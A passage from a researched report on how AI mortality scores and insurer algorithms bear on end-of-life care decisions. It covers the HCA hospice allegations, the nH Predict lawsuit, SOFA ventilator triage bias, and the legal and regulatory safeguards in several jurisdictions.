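The allegations remain unproven. They come from 33 clinicians at 16 hospitals, too many to dismiss as one team's grievance. But HCA had 184 hospitals, and the people who agreed to speak to a reporter were not a random sample. No published evidence shows that the vulnerability index caused anyone to withdraw life support.

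### The union, the hospices and the bonuses

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) published its own report, *Masking Mortality*, on the same day. *Masking Mortality* analysed Medicare claims and found that HCA hospitals' rate of transfers to hospice rose by more than 50% between 2017 and 2021, to nearly 40% above the national average. The share of these patients who died on the day of transfer rose from 7% to 18%, more than double the national average. Healthcare Dive (2023) reports these figures but also gives reasons for caution. The union represents HCA workers and had long fought the company over staffing. Its report also relied on a 2018 lawsuit by a former HCA surgery chief, who dropped the case after the government decided not to join it.

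The union's interest doesn't make its numbers wrong, but the rise in same-day deaths fits better with HCA moving dying patients into hospice at the last moment than with it steering patients there who could have recovered. Someone who dies on the day of transfer was probably dying already, while patients who could have recovered might have died days or weeks later. Last-moment transfers would improve the hospitals' mortality figures without necessarily shortening many lives. The rise also fits with doctors suggesting hospice too late, and the pandemic began during the period the union studied.

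The National Hospice and Palliative Care Organization (NHPCO), then the hospices' trade association, said it could not comment on HCA. In *Debunking Hospice Myths Propagated by Recent News Story* (2023), it objected that the NBC report could discourage conversations about dying, when families more often wish they had chosen hospice earlier. But it had already complained to CMS about a related practice at hospitals in general. In its letter, quoted in Home Health & Hospice Week's *Hospital Chain's Gaming Of Hospice Admissions Could Reflect Poorly On Industry*, it said hospices were under growing pressure to admit patients with perhaps hours to live so that the deaths would stay out of hospital statistics. Hospices that refused risked losing future referrals. The association's members earn money from hospice care, so they had little reason to invent a complaint about receiving too many patients.

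HCA also bought 80% of Brookdale's home health, hospice and outpatient therapy business for $400 million in 2021, according to the same article. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a disability-rights group, condemned HCA's reported use of policies and algorithms to deter patients from continuing life-prolonging care, and said it put profits ahead of disabled and chronically ill people.

HCA's 2026 proxy statement, as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, describes the bonuses at the centre of the dispute. For 2025, 80% of an executive's target bonus depended on a measure of operating profit and 20% on quality. The mortality index made up 15% of the quality part, or 3% of the whole target. Executives earned nothing for this measure if the index was 1.00 (as many deaths as expected) or higher, the target amount if it was 0.85, and double that if it was 0.70 or lower.

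In the table above, if 100 deaths are expected, moving 30 patients to hospice lowers an index of hospital deaths from 1.00 to 0.70. An executive would then receive the maximum payment for this measure instead of none, without saving anybody. SEIU argued that HCA's index could be lowered this way because it left out deaths after discharge.

Mortality accounted for a small part of the bonus HCA's chief executive, Sam Hazen, received for 2025. The company's mortality index was 0.613, which earned him the maximum for that measure, about $166,000 of a total bonus of about $5.4 million. Operating profit earned him about $4.4 million. The threshold for the maximum mortality payment was 0.70, so HCA's deaths could have been about 14% higher without reducing it. Moving one more patient to hospice that year would therefore not have increased Hazen's bonus, though in 2021 or 2022 the index may have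 been closer to a level where it mattered. These figures also exclude any money the hospital makes from shorter stays.

HCA has kept the measure in its executive bonus plan for 2026, with complications and mortality again making up 30% of the quality part, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HCA details 2026 exec bonus plan; longtime board member to retire*. In 2026, a shareholder campaign listed by PRI, an organisation for responsible investors, repeated the hospice allegation without adding new evidence. In North Carolina, a court cleared the attorney general's lawsuit against HCA for trial, according to Law360's *NC Attorney General's Clash With HCA Cleared For Trial*. That case concerns the quality of care at Mission Hospital in Asheville, so it is unlikely to settle whether HCA hospitals misused hospice.

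### An insurer's prediction of when care should end

If Ruth recovered enough to leave hospital, she might need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility. Under Medicare Advantage, a private insurer receives a fixed amount for each member and must pay for that care, so it saves money when the stay ends sooner. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates what care patients will need after hospital. The tool does not predict death and the case does not involve life support, but the case is relevant because the plaintiffs say a prediction replaced clinicians' judgement and the court has ordered the company to disclose how it used the tool.

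The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs filed the case in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and refuse to pay for care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an earlier investigation by the news outlet STAT, which reported that managers had set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

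Whether the 1% goal applied to each patient or to an average, it would have turned a tool described as a guide into a target. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so a goal for each patient would have left employees almost no room to respond to a slow recovery. If the goal applied to an average, they could have let one patient stay longer only if another left early.

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that owns the tool's developer, naviHealth, disputes this. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the tool gives families and providers information about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

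In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The remaining claims therefore depend on what the company promised its members. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they paid premiums for a claims review they did not receive. They could win on that point without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate.

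On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce some or all of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these documents include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. Such records could provide the evidence missing in the HCA case.

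As of filings in August 2026, the court had not decided whether the lawsuit could proceed as a class action or whether the allegations were true. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on a class action to 14 September. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, and the plaintiffs objected. By then, two patients who had been suing in their own names in February were represented by their estates.

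Mistaken denials are also hard to count. Only a small fraction of Medicare Advantage members appeal when an insurer refuses care, according to government data cited in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). A family that takes a relative home after a denial may never learn whether an appeal would have succeeded.

### Ranking patients for ventilators

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American states prepared to ration ventilators openly, using a score. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State During the Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pandemic* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public plans from 26 states. Most used SOFA, the organ-failure score, to help rank adults. Most allowed staff to take a ventilator from a patient who was not improving and give it to someone else.

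New York's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic would use SOFA scores to ration ventilators. Patients with a score of 7 or less, or with only one failing organ, would have the highest priority. Those with scores from 8 to 11 would come next, and those above 11 would have the lowest priority. A triage officer or committee, not the patient's own doctor, would make the decision. Staff would score each patient again after 48 hours and after 120 hours, and someone whose score had not improved enough could lose the ventilator.

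Ruth's deep coma would give her 4 SOFA points, and a low dose of the drug that maintains her blood pressure would give her 3. If her other organs were working normally, her total would be 7, which would give her the highest priority as long as she still moved in response to pain. The hospital's other software gives her an 85% risk of death. SOFA gives a brain injury at most 4 of its 24 points, so it can rate a patient as fairly well even when the injury is likely to kill her.

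New York did not activate its guidelines, even in the spring of 2020. Idaho activated crisis standards statewide in September 2021, and several other states did so for at least some hospitals. There is no well-documented case of an American hospital using such a plan to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another. Doctors may still have rationed informally, for instance by not offering a ventilator to someone they thought would die, and those decisions would be hard to find in the records.

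The SOFA score would have been a poor guide for triage. *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality of Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia Requiring Mechanical Ventilation* (Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the score had an AUROC of 0.59 in 675 patients, not much better than guessing. Age alone did better, at 0.66. These patients were harder to tell apart because they were all sick enough to need a ventilator, but they are the people a triage committee would have had to rank.

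The errors also differed by race. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) studied 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. A simulation based on a widely used triage plan wrongly excluded 9.4% of the Black patients, about 2,600 people, from the highest priority group.

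Part of the error comes from creatinine, a waste product that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and it can keep creatinine high for years. A patient with a stable level of 2.5 milligrams per decilitre gets 2 points even on an ordinary day, although the score is meant to reflect how sick someone is now. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the racial error. Another score the researchers tested ranked patients by risk better than SOFA did (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.68) but still overestimated Black patients' risk.

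Disability-rights groups objected to several plans before hospitals could use them. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe traumatic brain injury as possibly poor candidates for ventilators. The state withdrew it in April 2020 after complaints to the federal civil rights office. People who use a ventilator at home feared that if they went to hospital, staff might give their own machine to somebody else.

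SOFA can also penalise a disability directly. It measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. A man with cerebral palsy who is fully alert but can't speak might get only 1 of those 5. His coma score would then be 11 instead of 15, which adds 2 points to his SOFA score. That could move him from the highest priority group to the next, even though he might be as likely to survive pneumonia as a similar patient who can speak. Some states later told hospitals to adjust the score for such patients.

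Supporters of triage plans reply that hospitals would have to choose somehow. Giving ventilators to whoever arrives first favours people who can get to a hospital quickly, and leaving the choice to each doctor leaves room for hidden prejudice. These are reasonable arguments for having a plan, but not for using SOFA in particular. Because Alabama's criteria were published, disability groups could challenge them before anyone lost a ventilator, whereas outsiders can't examine HCA's vulnerability index.

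### Care that helps patients and costs less

Palliative care can save a hospital money because it helps patients. In *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (2010), Temel, Greer and colleagues randomly assigned 151 people with advanced lung cancer to standard care, either alone or with early palliative care. The palliative care group had better quality of life and less depression. Fewer patients in that group received aggressive treatment near the end of life (33% compared with 54%), yet the group's median survival was longer (11.6 months compared with 8.9).

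The survival benefit may not be general. Kavalieratos, Corbelli and colleagues (2016) combined the results of many trials in *Association Between Palliative Care and Patient and Caregiver Outcomes* and found improvements in quality of life and symptoms but no overall difference in survival. Patients who feel better and live as long still benefit, however much the hospital saves.

*Economics of Palliative Care for Hospitalized Adults With Serious Illness* (May, Normand and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies of 133,118 hospital patients. Hospital costs were about $3,200 lower per stay for patients who had a palliative care consultation within three days of admission. The difference was about $4,250 for patients with cancer and $2,100 for others. The studies were not randomised, and patients who accept an early consultation may already be less likely to want expensive treatment.

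A later randomised trial gives less reason to expect large savings. *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic orders for palliative care consultations at 11 hospitals. The orders raised the share of patients who had a consultation from 16.6% to 43.9%, but the typical length of stay hardly changed. The trial could still have missed a moderate effect. If each additional consultation shortened a stay by 10%, the average stay across all patients would fall by less than 3%, which is within the trial's margin of error.

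Some of the evidence on hospice savings comes from interested parties. KFF Health News' *Hospice's Bad Reputation Amid Fraud Crisis Will Hurt Patients, Industry Experts Warn* cites a University of Chicago estimate, commissioned by industry associations, that hospice saved taxpayers more than $3 billion in 2019. The article also reports that in May 2026 CMS stopped new hospices from enrolling in Medicare for six months over fraud concerns.

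A saving is therefore weak evidence of motive. Suppose one woman with incurable cancer learns what a ventilator would involve, refuses it and goes home with hospice care. A second woman wanted every treatment, but the unit needed her bed, so her doctor told her family she had no chance. The hospital might save $20,000 in each case. Its accounts would not show which woman received good care, and a rising hospice rate like HCA's could include many patients like either of them.

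Researchers can learn more by checking whether decisions change when the financial incentive changes but patients' needs do not. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes such a study of hospices. Medicare limits a hospice's annual revenue to an average amount per patient (about $32,000 in 2023), and the hospice must repay any excess. The researchers found that hospices on course to exceed the limit discharged more patients alive. A similar study could test whether hospitals are more likely to withdraw life support when the intensive care unit is full, comparing patients with the same predicted risk and stated wishes.

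## Who is answerable in law?

Suppose the doctors want to switch off Ruth's ventilator, but her husband refuses because he has learned about the 15% chance and thinks she would take it. The hospital's location determines whether the doctors may switch it off anyway, and at what point her score of 85% could affect the outcome.

### When the family refuses

Of the four places compared here, the Netherlands gives doctors the most discretion. As Thoral and colleagues explain, Dutch doctors may withdraw treatment they consider futile, though many guidelines advise them to decide in a multidisciplinary meeting and to ask the family about the patient's values. A relative representing a patient can refuse treatment on her behalf but can't demand treatment outside the professional standard. Ruth's husband could ask for a second opinion or seek an urgent court order. Unless he went to court, nobody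 outside the hospital would examine the score or how much the doctor had relied on it.

Texas also lets doctors stop treatment over a family's objection, but only after a fixed procedure. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) changed that procedure from 1 September 2023. The procedure covers patients who are incompetent or can't communicate. If Ruth's doctor refuses to follow her husband's decision, an ethics or medical committee must review the refusal, and the doctor can't be a member. Her husband must get seven days' notice of the meeting, up from 48 hours, according to the Texas Hospital Association's *HB 3162*.

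The hospital has to keep treating Ruth during the review. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must continue treatment for 25 more days (10 before 2023) and help look for another hospital willing to take her. After that, it may stop treatment unless a court grants more time. Prince and colleagues leave out this waiting period when they summarise Texas law as allowing withdrawal once the doctor has consulted an ethics committee.

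The Texas committee must consider Ruth's well-being but may not judge her quality of life. This rule protects disabled patients, but it could also make a mortality score more persuasive, because the score is one of the few numbers the committee has that doesn't describe quality of life. The committee may consider whether treatment would only prolong her dying, but an 85% predicted risk of death doesn't establish that on its own.

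Doctors and hospitals that follow the Texas procedure are protected from civil and criminal liability. If a wrong score misled the committee, Ruth's husband might have nobody to sue. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* also requires hospitals to report each use of the process to the state within 180 days of the written notice. Because those reports cover only disputes, the hospital would have had nothing to report in the earlier version of Ruth's case, where her husband agreed after hearing that she had no chance.

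In Ontario, doctors need consent to withdraw life support. The Supreme Court of Canada decided this in *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), holding that withdrawal counts as treatment under the province's consent law. The patient's doctors believed he was in a permanent vegetative state after brain surgery and an infection, and his wife refused to let them withdraw his ventilator. While the case was going through the courts, doctors changed his diagnosis to minimally conscious, which they could do only because his treatment had continued.

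Ontario doctors who think a surrogate is deciding wrongly can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal. The board first asks whether the patient expressed a relevant wish while she was capable. If Ruth once said that she would take any chance of survival, the board would normally follow that wish, whatever the score. If nobody knows what she wanted, the board considers her best interests, including whether treatment is likely to help. The doctors could then offer the 85% as evidence.

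The court in *Rasouli* interpreted an Ontario statute, so the decision doesn't settle the law in other provinces, although Prince and colleagues describe all of Canada as prohibiting withdrawal without agreement. Even in Ontario, the rule can differ for withholding treatment. In 2019 a court there held that doctors did not need consent to withhold resuscitation they considered medically inappropriate.

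In England, doctors must act in the best interests of a patient who can't decide. They have to consult the family, but a relative can make the decision only if the patient granted that power in advance in a formal document that expressly covers life-sustaining treatment. If the doctors and family still disagree, the hospital should ask the Court of Protection to rule. In *Aintree v. James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that treatment can be worthwhile even if it doesn't cure the patient or return her to good health, and that judges should try to see the matter from her point of view. Judges will not order a doctor to give treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate.

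An English judge would probably hear about Ruth's score from a medical expert. Her husband's lawyer could ask the expert how many patients with scores near 85% had survived, whether doctors had withdrawn treatment from those who died, and whether sedation had distorted her coma score. Of the four systems, only Ontario's and England's normally put a dispute like this before someone outside the hospital who can decide, while Ruth is still alive, what is best for her.

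### If the prediction was wrong

If Ruth's husband sued for negligence after her death, he would have to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. A wrong prediction would not be enough by itself. Following the model may have been reasonable if the doctor could not have detected its error, but probably not if Ruth's notes recorded the heavy sedation that distorted her score.

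English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether their reasons withstand logical scrutiny. American states word the test differently but usually give great weight to accepted practice. Accepted practice does not require doctors to consult a mortality model before withdrawing life support, so a doctor is unlikely to be negligent merely for ignoring one. That could change if a model performed well in good trials.

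A doctor can also be wrong to reject a score. Suppose Ruth's doctor dismisses a correct 85% risk of death and treats her for three more weeks, and she dies after much suffering. Her family could find it hard to sue successfully, because courts have been reluctant to treat a longer life as an injury. Their claim is stronger if staff ignored Ruth's written refusal of treatment. Fear of being sued therefore probably makes doctors more likely to continue treatment when the family wants it.

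Causation is a serious obstacle for a family that sues over a withdrawal. A court may accept that switching off the ventilator caused Ruth's death that afternoon, but it must also decide what she lost. If 85% was correct, she would probably have died in hospital anyway. English law generally gives no damages for losing a chance of recovery that was below 50%. Some American states do, usually in proportion to the chance:

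damages = chance lost × value of the life lost

If a court valued the years Ruth would have had at $1 million, a lost 15% chance of survival would be worth $150,000. If her true risk of death had been 45%, her husband could argue that she would probably have survived and ask for much more. But he would have to prove the 45%, and the hospital could defend the withdrawal by citing the model's 85%, the same mistaken estimate that led to it.

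In a claim about consent, Ruth's husband could argue that he would have refused if the doctor had told him about the 15% chance. He wouldn't need to show that the model was inaccurate.

### What mock jurors think

Nobody seems to have tested how jurors would judge a doctor who withdrew life support because of a mortality score. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested related cases in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended the unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

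Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave more than 1,300 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
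|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right clearly hurt the radiologist's case. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist helped only a little compared with using no AI, and that difference could be due to chance. If jurors treat prognosis the same way, Ruth's doctor would gain little by pointing out that the software had also expected Ruth to die. The doctor would be in more trouble if she had withdrawn treatment when the software predicted a low risk of death.

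But Ruth's death, unlike a missed bleed, would not look like a mistake. The participants also answered without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with each other. The finding about standard treatment is hard to apply to Ruth because the two sides would dispute whether withdrawal on day four counts as standard care.

### Suing the hospital or the vendor

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. Many American doctors don't work for the hospital where they practice, but a hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. Ruth's husband could argue that the committee should not have made a withdrawal order the default, or that the hospital never checked the model on its own patients. This argument would cover the decisions of the people who chose the threshold, which a claim against the doctor alone would not.

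The vendor is harder to hold liable. American courts have not settled whether all software counts as a product under strict liability law. A vendor can also argue that it warned the doctor, who was responsible for deciding how to act on the warning. Its contract may require the hospital to pay for any claims. In the European Union, a new product liability directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

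No court appears to have published a ruling on a mortality score used in deciding to withdraw life support. *Rasouli* and similar cases were about doctors' own prognoses, and the lawsuit over nH Predict is about payment for rehabilitation.

### When the FDA treats a score as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The agency published a revision of the document on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

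To qualify, software must work with medical information and give recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, generally treated a risk score as too specific to qualify. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against certain scores that otherwise meet the conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that this doesn't make scoring permissible in every case.

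One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It uses the patient's characteristics and published evidence, and doctors and patients use the result to plan before surgery. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this software, but it does intend to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care.

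The alerts at NYU Langone and OSF HealthCare are closer to the transplant example, because they predict weeks or months ahead and prompt a discussion. The rescue alerts at RWJBarnabas look more like a device. They resemble another FDA example, software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration and alerts staff.

Ruth's 85% fits neither mortality example neatly. It predicts death in hospital, but her doctors would use it to decide whether to stop treatment, not to escalate it. The software that drafts a withdrawal order is easier to classify because it gives a specific treatment directive, so it fails the condition about leaving the decision to a professional. The FDA makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate, but Ruth's doctors could also continue treatment or agree on a time-limited trial.

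The Danish model that predicts death from a photograph would probably also count as a medical device in the United States. Staff took the pictures to confirm patients' identities, but the FDA treats an image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

The FDA bases the condition about independent review partly on automation bias, which it says gets worse when a doctor has to act urgently. It recommends that software show which inputs it needs, describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it, and warn about missing or unexpected data. A warning that Ruth's coma score came from a period of sedation might have prevented the error. But the guidance is non-binding. It also concerns the software, so even full FDA approval would not settle whether her doctor was right to withdraw treatment.

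### A transparency rule that is ending

Hospitals briefly had another way to learn about a model. Federal rules from 2024 covered developers that supplied predictive tools with their certified health records. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these developers had to provide technical information, called source attributes, so that users could judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. ONC, the federal office in charge of the rules, urged clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to ask their developers to "show me the source attributes!"

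The same office dropped the requirement in a rule published in October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and ends developers' duty to provide source attributes and carry out the related risk management, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). One reason the office gave was that developers had reported little interest among clinical users.

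Low use is a weak reason to remove the information. Ruth's doctor may never open it during a busy shift, but the hospital committee would need it to choose a model and set a threshold. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep the requirement.

Developers may still provide the information voluntarily. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the dropped functions will depend on contracts instead, which favours hospitals with the lawyers and buying power to insist on them. A vendor that wants its software to stay outside the FDA's device rules also has a reason to describe how it built and tested the model, because the FDA recommends providing much the same information.

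### Discrimination by a score

Hospitals that receive federal money have a separate duty not to discriminate through the tools they use in patient care. Under section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty covers paper tools, such as triage flowcharts, as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

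Most mortality models use age, so a hospital would have to examine them, though it wouldn't necessarily have to remove age, which helps to predict death. The SOFA score overestimated Black patients' risk of death, but race isn't one of its inputs, so a hospital could read the rule's duty to look for risky tools as not covering that problem. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

Hospitals had to comply by May 2025. That October, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the other provisions remain in force, according to the government's notice in the Federal Register (2026). It is less clear how actively officials will enforce the duty on decision tools. The American College of Radiology pointed to changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance. The Department of Health and Human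 Services has also announced a rule removing provisions based on unequal effects from its separate regulations on race. That makes federal action less likely where a score causes unintended harm to one racial group more than another.

The department's 2024 disability rule, part 84 of the same code, applies more directly to decisions like Ruth's. It bars federally funded hospitals from denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less or that the person would be a burden on others. The rule took effect in July 2024, but its future is uncertain because a group of states challenged it in court that September.

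The rule doesn't force doctors to give treatment that won't work for a particular patient. Ruth may also refuse treatment, through her husband if necessary, because she wouldn't want to live with severe disability. But the hospital would risk breaking the rule if it made that judgement for her. A committee that withdrew treatment from everyone likely to need lifelong care would run that risk even if its model predicted disability perfectly.

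Few state laws on AI cover a hospital's own treatment decisions, since many concern insurers or chatbots. Texas is an exception. Since September 2025, it has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, to tell the patient and review the AI-generated records. Ruth's husband might learn from this disclosure that the hospital had used a model, but not that its threshold was 80% or that somebody had chosen withdrawal as the default.

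### The European AI Act

A mortality model can be high-risk under the European Union's AI Act for two reasons. One is that it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. European device rules require this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and they put the software in the strictest class if those decisions could cause death. A model sold to guide the withdrawal of life support would almost certainly qualify. A model that a hospital builds only for its own patients may not need the outside assessment, so its status under the Act is less clear.

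The Act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. This could cover a score that ranked patients in an emergency department for scarce ventilators.

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or ignore its output. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it. If Ruth's doctor has to write a reason for rejecting a draft order but can accept it with one click, the hospital could struggle to show that it has met this duty.

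These duties were due to start applying to listed uses in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but only for the listed uses. If a model is high-risk only because it is a medical device, Ruth's husband would not have that right.

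### Can a score itself be the decision?

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it less certain that a hospital falls outside this restriction just because a doctor signs every order to withdraw life support.

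The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the figure, and the company gave only general information. It argued that it merely produced scores and that banks made the decisions.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

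Ruth's vendor argues, as SCHUFA did, that it only sells predictions. Her score is an automated estimate based on personal data, and ending her life support has a significant effect on her. Whether her doctor draws strongly on the score is harder to decide. A doctor who examines Ruth and asks about her wishes probably does not, but one who signs because of the score alone probably does, so the legal result could differ even though the signed form is the same.

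The hospital's records could help a court tell whether doctors usually followed the score. Suppose doctors withdrew life support from 20% of patients with a score of 79% and from 90% of those with a score of 81%. By the reasoning of the Stanford alert study, such a jump would be strong evidence that doctors were following the score. A high rate of withdrawal among all flagged patients would be much weaker evidence, because many of them would be dying anyway.

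If Article 22 applied, the hospital would have difficulty complying. An automated decision based on health data generally needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and Ruth is unconscious and has not consented. The hospital would also have to explain how the software had used her data and let someone contest the decision on her behalf.

No court seems to have applied the ruling to a decision about life support, and it might not extend to one. The case concerned contracts with banks, where a separate company produced the score. Unlike a loan officer, a doctor also has a professional duty to decide for each patient, so a court might presume that she had used her own judgement unless somebody proved otherwise. The ruling binds courts in the Netherlands but not in England, because the UK has left the EU.

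The GDPR protects living people and leaves each member state to decide whether to protect the data of the dead. Ruth's husband could use it to challenge the score while she was on the ventilator, but after she died he might no longer have the right to ask how the software had reached 85%.

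## Which safeguards would keep the decision with people?

A court can examine Ruth's case only if somebody brings it, and a negligence claim would come after her death. Her hospital can adopt safeguards that take effect while she is still on the ventilator. Each one addresses a particular failure, but staff can treat almost any of them as a formality.

### Before the software goes live

To keep staff from using a score for something nobody tested it for, the hospital can write down the model's purpose and forbid other uses. Ruth's hospital might write: "Use this score to decide whether to offer a palliative care consultation. Do not use it to decide about life support or beds." Balcarcel and colleagues explain that developers of a model that guides treatment need to work out how treatment changes the outcome, while developers of a model that only estimates risk may not need to. A hospital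 that starts using a referral score for decisions about life support therefore needs new evidence, even if the software is the same.

Doctors can easily ignore a ban. The intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH) score grades the severity of a bleed in the brain. Nina Massad, a neurologist at the University of Miami, told Kusterbeck that its creators meant it to help clinicians communicate and explicitly discouraged its use for bedside prognosis, yet doctors still use it that way. In data on 12,426 stroke patients, she and her colleagues found that higher scores were strongly associated with withdrawal of life support, including early withdrawal. The association doesn't prove that the scores influenced doctors, because patients with higher scores also have worse bleeds. Still, a hospital that wants a ban to work should probably leave the score off its intensive care screens and log who opens it.

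The hospital also needs to test the model on its own patients, since percentages that were accurate elsewhere may not be accurate there. For example, it might look at 50 past intensive care patients to whom the model gave a 90% or higher chance of dying, and find that 44 of them died. That 88% death rate is close to the prediction, but doctors had withdrawn life support from 30 of the 44. Of the 20 patients who stayed on treatment, 6 (30%) survived. If all 50 had stayed on treatment, the survival rate would have been 12% if none of the 30 could have survived, and 30% if they had the same chances as the other 20. A validation report that gives only the 88% leaves out this range, and the committee could approve the model without knowing about the withdrawals.

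Conventional tests can also perform worse in ordinary use. The European guidelines on care after cardiac arrest, *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025), describe two EEG patterns that very reliably indicated a poor outcome in most earlier research. When hospitals in a large trial assessed the patterns themselves in 845 patients, specificity was only 93%, meaning that about 7 in 100 patients who went on to have a good outcome had shown one of the patterns.

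The last step before launch is to make one person responsible for the threshold, because a committee can always say that a doctor was supposed to check each case. That person records why the threshold is 80% and how many wrong flags the hospital accepts for each correct one. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that frequent updates to a model can introduce new biases, so the same person should also repeat the validation whenever the vendor changes the software. This safeguard doesn't work if the person responsible has left the hospital or cannot switch the model off.

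### Judging the patient before seeing the score

A doctor who sees 85% first may build her own opinion around it. The hospital can instead have the software ask for her estimate and reasons, save them with the time, and only then show the score. If she changes her mind, the hospital can measure how far she moved:

weight given to the score = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

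Suppose Ruth's doctor first writes down a 60% risk of death, sees the AI's score of 85%, and settles on 80%. She has moved 20 of the 25 points towards the score, giving it a weight of 0.8. If the average weight across many patients is close to 1, doctors are adopting the score. They may be right to give it some weight, but the hospital could measure its influence without knowing which patients could have survived.

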